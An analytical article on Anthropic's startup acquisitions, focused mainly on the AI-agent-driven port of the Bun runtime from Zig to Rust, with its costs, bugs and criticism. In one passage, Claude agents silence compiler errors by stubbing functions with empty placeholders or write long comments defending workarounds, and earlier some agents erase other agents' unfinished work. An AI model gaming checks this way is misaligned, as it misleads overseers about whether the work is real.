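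The filing does not have to give a price for each deal, because accounting rules let a company combine purchases that are too small to matter individually. All seven were probably small by Anthropic's standards. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Sacra's figures, about 330 times the reported price of Coefficient Bio. Anthropic may have paid for a startup even if the filing does not name it. Sacra's profile uses the filing for revenue, losses and computing costs but does not discuss acquisitions.

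An amendment of November 2 added accounts up to September 30, late enough to cover every deal from Humanloop to Stainless. Anthropic bought Opaque and Mithril in October, so those deals could appear in the accounts only as later events.

The accounts could also show a much lower price than the press reported, and both could be right. When founders would lose shares by leaving early, accountants generally treat those shares as pay for future work and exclude them from the purchase price. If half of the $400 million for Coefficient Bio depended on the team staying for four years, Anthropic would record a purchase of $200 million, followed by about $50 million a year in staff costs.

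## What the founders have done at Anthropic

Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, has the fullest public record of work since joining Anthropic. He was still announcing new features in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) on October 10, 2026, ten months after the sale.

The other founders' work is harder to follow from outside. Stackforce's *Raza Habib*, a copy of a professional profile from about May 2026, lists Habib, Humanloop's former chief executive, as a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic. AI companies give that title to engineers and researchers of all kinds, so it reveals little about Habib's work. The profile's summary still describes Habib as building Humanloop, so the profile is partly out of date.

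| Founder | Startup | Latest role with evidence | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarred Sumner | Bun | Develops Bun at Anthropic | Sumner's release post, October 2026 |
| Raza Habib | Humanloop | Member of technical staff | Stackforce, about May 2026 |
| Peter Hayes, Jordan Burgess | Humanloop | Joined, job unconfirmed | Built In, on the August 2025 deal |
| Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs, Ross Girshick | Vercept | Joined, jobs unconfirmed | GeekWire, on the February 2026 deal |
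| Samuel Stanton, Nathan Frey, Aris Theologis | Coefficient Bio | Healthcare and life sciences, if the whole team moved | Pulse 2.0, on the April 2026 deal |
| Alex Rattray | Stainless | Joined with the team to work on the Claude Platform | Rattray's announcement, May 2026 |
| Cody Tranbarger | Mithril Medicine | Presumably joined | Mathrubhumi, October 2026 |

Which of Opaque's founders joined is unconfirmed. For most of the others, the evidence dates from the time of the deal, so it doesn't show whether they have stayed. Even Habib's profile dates from about nine months in, before the usual one-year vesting cliff.

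### Why Sumner moved Bun to Rust

Sumner's largest project at Anthropic has been translating Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust to address memory-management errors. A program reserves memory for data and has to release it afterwards. If it never does, its memory use keeps growing, which is called a memory leak. If it releases the memory too early and then uses it again, it may crash or read the wrong data.

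Zig programmers release memory manually, while JavaScript's garbage collector releases unused memory automatically. Bun had to combine the two, so its programmers had to work out which side was responsible for each piece of data. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, called this a major source of crashes and leaks. In one case, Bun leaked about 3 MB each time a running program used it to bundle code. After 2,000 rounds of bundling, the old version held 6.7 GB of memory, while the Rust version levelled off at about 0.6 GB.

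Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. Rust also releases memory automatically once the program has finished with it. In Zig, the programmer has to remember to release memory everywhere it's needed, including in error-handling code that rarely runs.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it by hand, and could not fix bugs or add features in the meantime. So the team had planned to keep Zig and adopt stricter coding rules. Sumner then decided to spend a week testing whether Claude Fable 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, could do the translation, though he did not expect it to work.

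### How Sumner directed the Claude agents

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which was 600 lines long according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Other Claude agents then went through the data structures in the code and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

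The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and split the job across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent then applied their corrections. Sumner kept the jobs separate because a model that has just written code tends to favor accepting it, as a person does. In one case a reviewer noticed that the new code, which had compiled without errors, would release memory while another part of the program was still using it.

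At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some silenced errors by replacing a function with an empty placeholder, or wrote long comments defending a workaround. Sumner mostly corrected the instructions rather than the code. In this case, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

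Bun's existing tests then checked the result. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and test what Bun does rather than how its code is written, so the same tests worked on both versions. The Linux suite had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. When the agents first ran the suite on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. On May 14, 2026, eleven days after the work began, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, then merged about a million lines of new code into Bun.

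### What it cost and how it turned out

Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cached reads. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and cached reads are tokens it has already processed, which cost much less. The total was about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or roughly 16 cents per line.

Anthropic's cost was lower, because its list prices include a profit, as The Pragmatic Engineer points out. But Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the figure doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in *The Pulse*, still called it "an incredible deal", and said Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's, so the same method could work much worse on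 other programs.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since version 2.1.181, released on June 17. Its typical startup time on Linux fell 10%, from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Otherwise, Sumner wrote, "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked the switch independently in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*. He searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the number of an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust files.

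Bun 1.4, the stable release for everyone else, followed on August 20. In the release notes, Bun (2026) reported that Claude Code's typical processor use had fallen from 5.8% to 2.5%, and attributed the drop to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules garbage collection. The improvement is therefore the team's work, but it probably didn't come from Rust itself.

The port also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code included checks that confirm an assumption as the program runs. Zig always ran the instructions inside these checks, but released software skips the Rust checks that replaced them. One check contained an instruction Bun needed, so a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it stopped working in some projects.

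### Objections from Zig's creator and Bun's users

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, admitted he had doubted that AI could manage the port, but objected to much of Sumner's account. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asked why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed code when they had missed so many bugs in the Zig version.

The tests mainly checked that the new Bun behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler checked for memory errors that tests tend to miss. Neither can catch a new mistake in a situation nobody thought to test, and the 19 bugs got through both. About 4% of the Rust code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less. Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner read many of them beside the Zig original, so "unreviewed" is too strong a description. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly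 Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on similar grounds, as careful engineering rather than the result of a single prompt.

Kelley also argued that Bun could have had many of the improvements without leaving Zig. This is largely right for file size. By Sumner's own figures, the port itself accounted for 6.8 MB of the about 18 MB saved on Linux. Kelley also complained that Sumner gave no figures for how long the Rust version takes to compile, since fast compilation is one of Zig's strengths.

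They also disagree about the facts. Sumner wrote that the team had been fuzzing the old version around the clock, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Kelley replied that the team had told Zig's developers on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. On Hacker News, one reader pointed out that the tool Sumner named does test Bun itself, and another answered that Kelley was complaining about the conflicting stories. Outsiders cannot settle this without a record of the calls.

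Kelley is not neutral. Bun was one of Zig's best-known users, and its donations of $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation stopped after Anthropic bought the company. But Kelley had thought poorly of Bun's code for years before the acquisition, and claimed to be glad to see Bun go.

Bun's users complained more about delays and the amount of automated work. Sumner had announced the new version for July 7, but it came out more than six weeks late. Lockwood counted 1,277 open code proposals from Bun's Claude-powered bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen put the project's total at over 5,000 in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, and counted 15,800 changes by the bot in a month against 790 by Sumner. The code isn't necessarily bad, because a bot can make proposals easily and the team can ignore them. But a small team can't read thousands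 of proposals closely, so Bun now depends heavily on its tests and on Claude's reviews of its own work.

The release eased some of the worries. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes how Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, moved to Bun 1.4.4 in October and stopped shipping Node.js alongside it. A Japanese developer's upgrade log, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), lists four things that broke, all fixable with small edits.

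### Whether Bun's promises have held

The promises about public development and Node.js compatibility have largely been kept. Lockwood and Piirainen could count the bot's proposals only because the work was still public on GitHub. Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3 did, though it is still not fully compatible. Piirainen's long list of complaints doesn't mention a change to the open-source licence, so the licence has probably stayed the same.

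It is harder to check whether the same team still works on Bun full-time. Five people signed the 1.4 release notes, but Bun had 14 staff around the time of its second funding round, and the other nine may still work on it without having signed.

When Bun was sold, Sumner also promised that it would "ship faster". But it had no stable release for 100 days between May 12 and August 20, the longest gap since 2022. Releases then sped up, and version 1.4.4 was out by the end of October.

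Claude Code got the Rust version of Bun two months before the stable release, although anyone could install a preview. Sumner had promised that Bun would be more independent than other companies' engines, and this timing could look like favouritism. Anthropic also tried the new version on its own customers first, which probably made it safer for everyone else.

### Product changes at the other teams

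Sumner's port is unusually easy to trace. The code is public, Claude Code contains it, and the startup-time figures compare two versions released close together, so other causes are unlikely to explain the difference. The acquisition probably mattered because, although Bun could have come up with $165,000 on its own, it would presumably have had to wait for the public release of Fable 5.

A product change that merely follows a deal is much weaker evidence. If Claude got better at operating desktop software in the months after Anthropic bought Vercept, the improvement might have had other causes. Anthropic was already working on computer use before the deal, and new models tend to improve at many tasks at once. A model released within a few weeks would also have been mostly finished before Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick arrived. Anthropic may have bought Vercept because it had already decided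 to put more effort into computer use, and that decision could explain both the deal and the improvement. A release or paper that named one of the three and described their part in it would be far better evidence.

The same problem applies to Humanloop. If Anthropic added tools for testing prompts, they might be the work of Habib, Hayes and Burgess, but Anthropic had good reason to build them anyway because business customers want them. Stainless generated Anthropic's SDKs as a supplier before the purchase, so a new SDK after May 2026 would show an effect of the purchase only if it did something that wasn't possible under the old arrangement.

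Coefficient Bio's team had been at Anthropic for about eight months by early December 2026, a short time in drug research, where a single round of laboratory experiments can take months. Anthropic bought Opaque and Mithril only in October, so any work it released that autumn on data security or muscle disease was probably under way before their people arrived.
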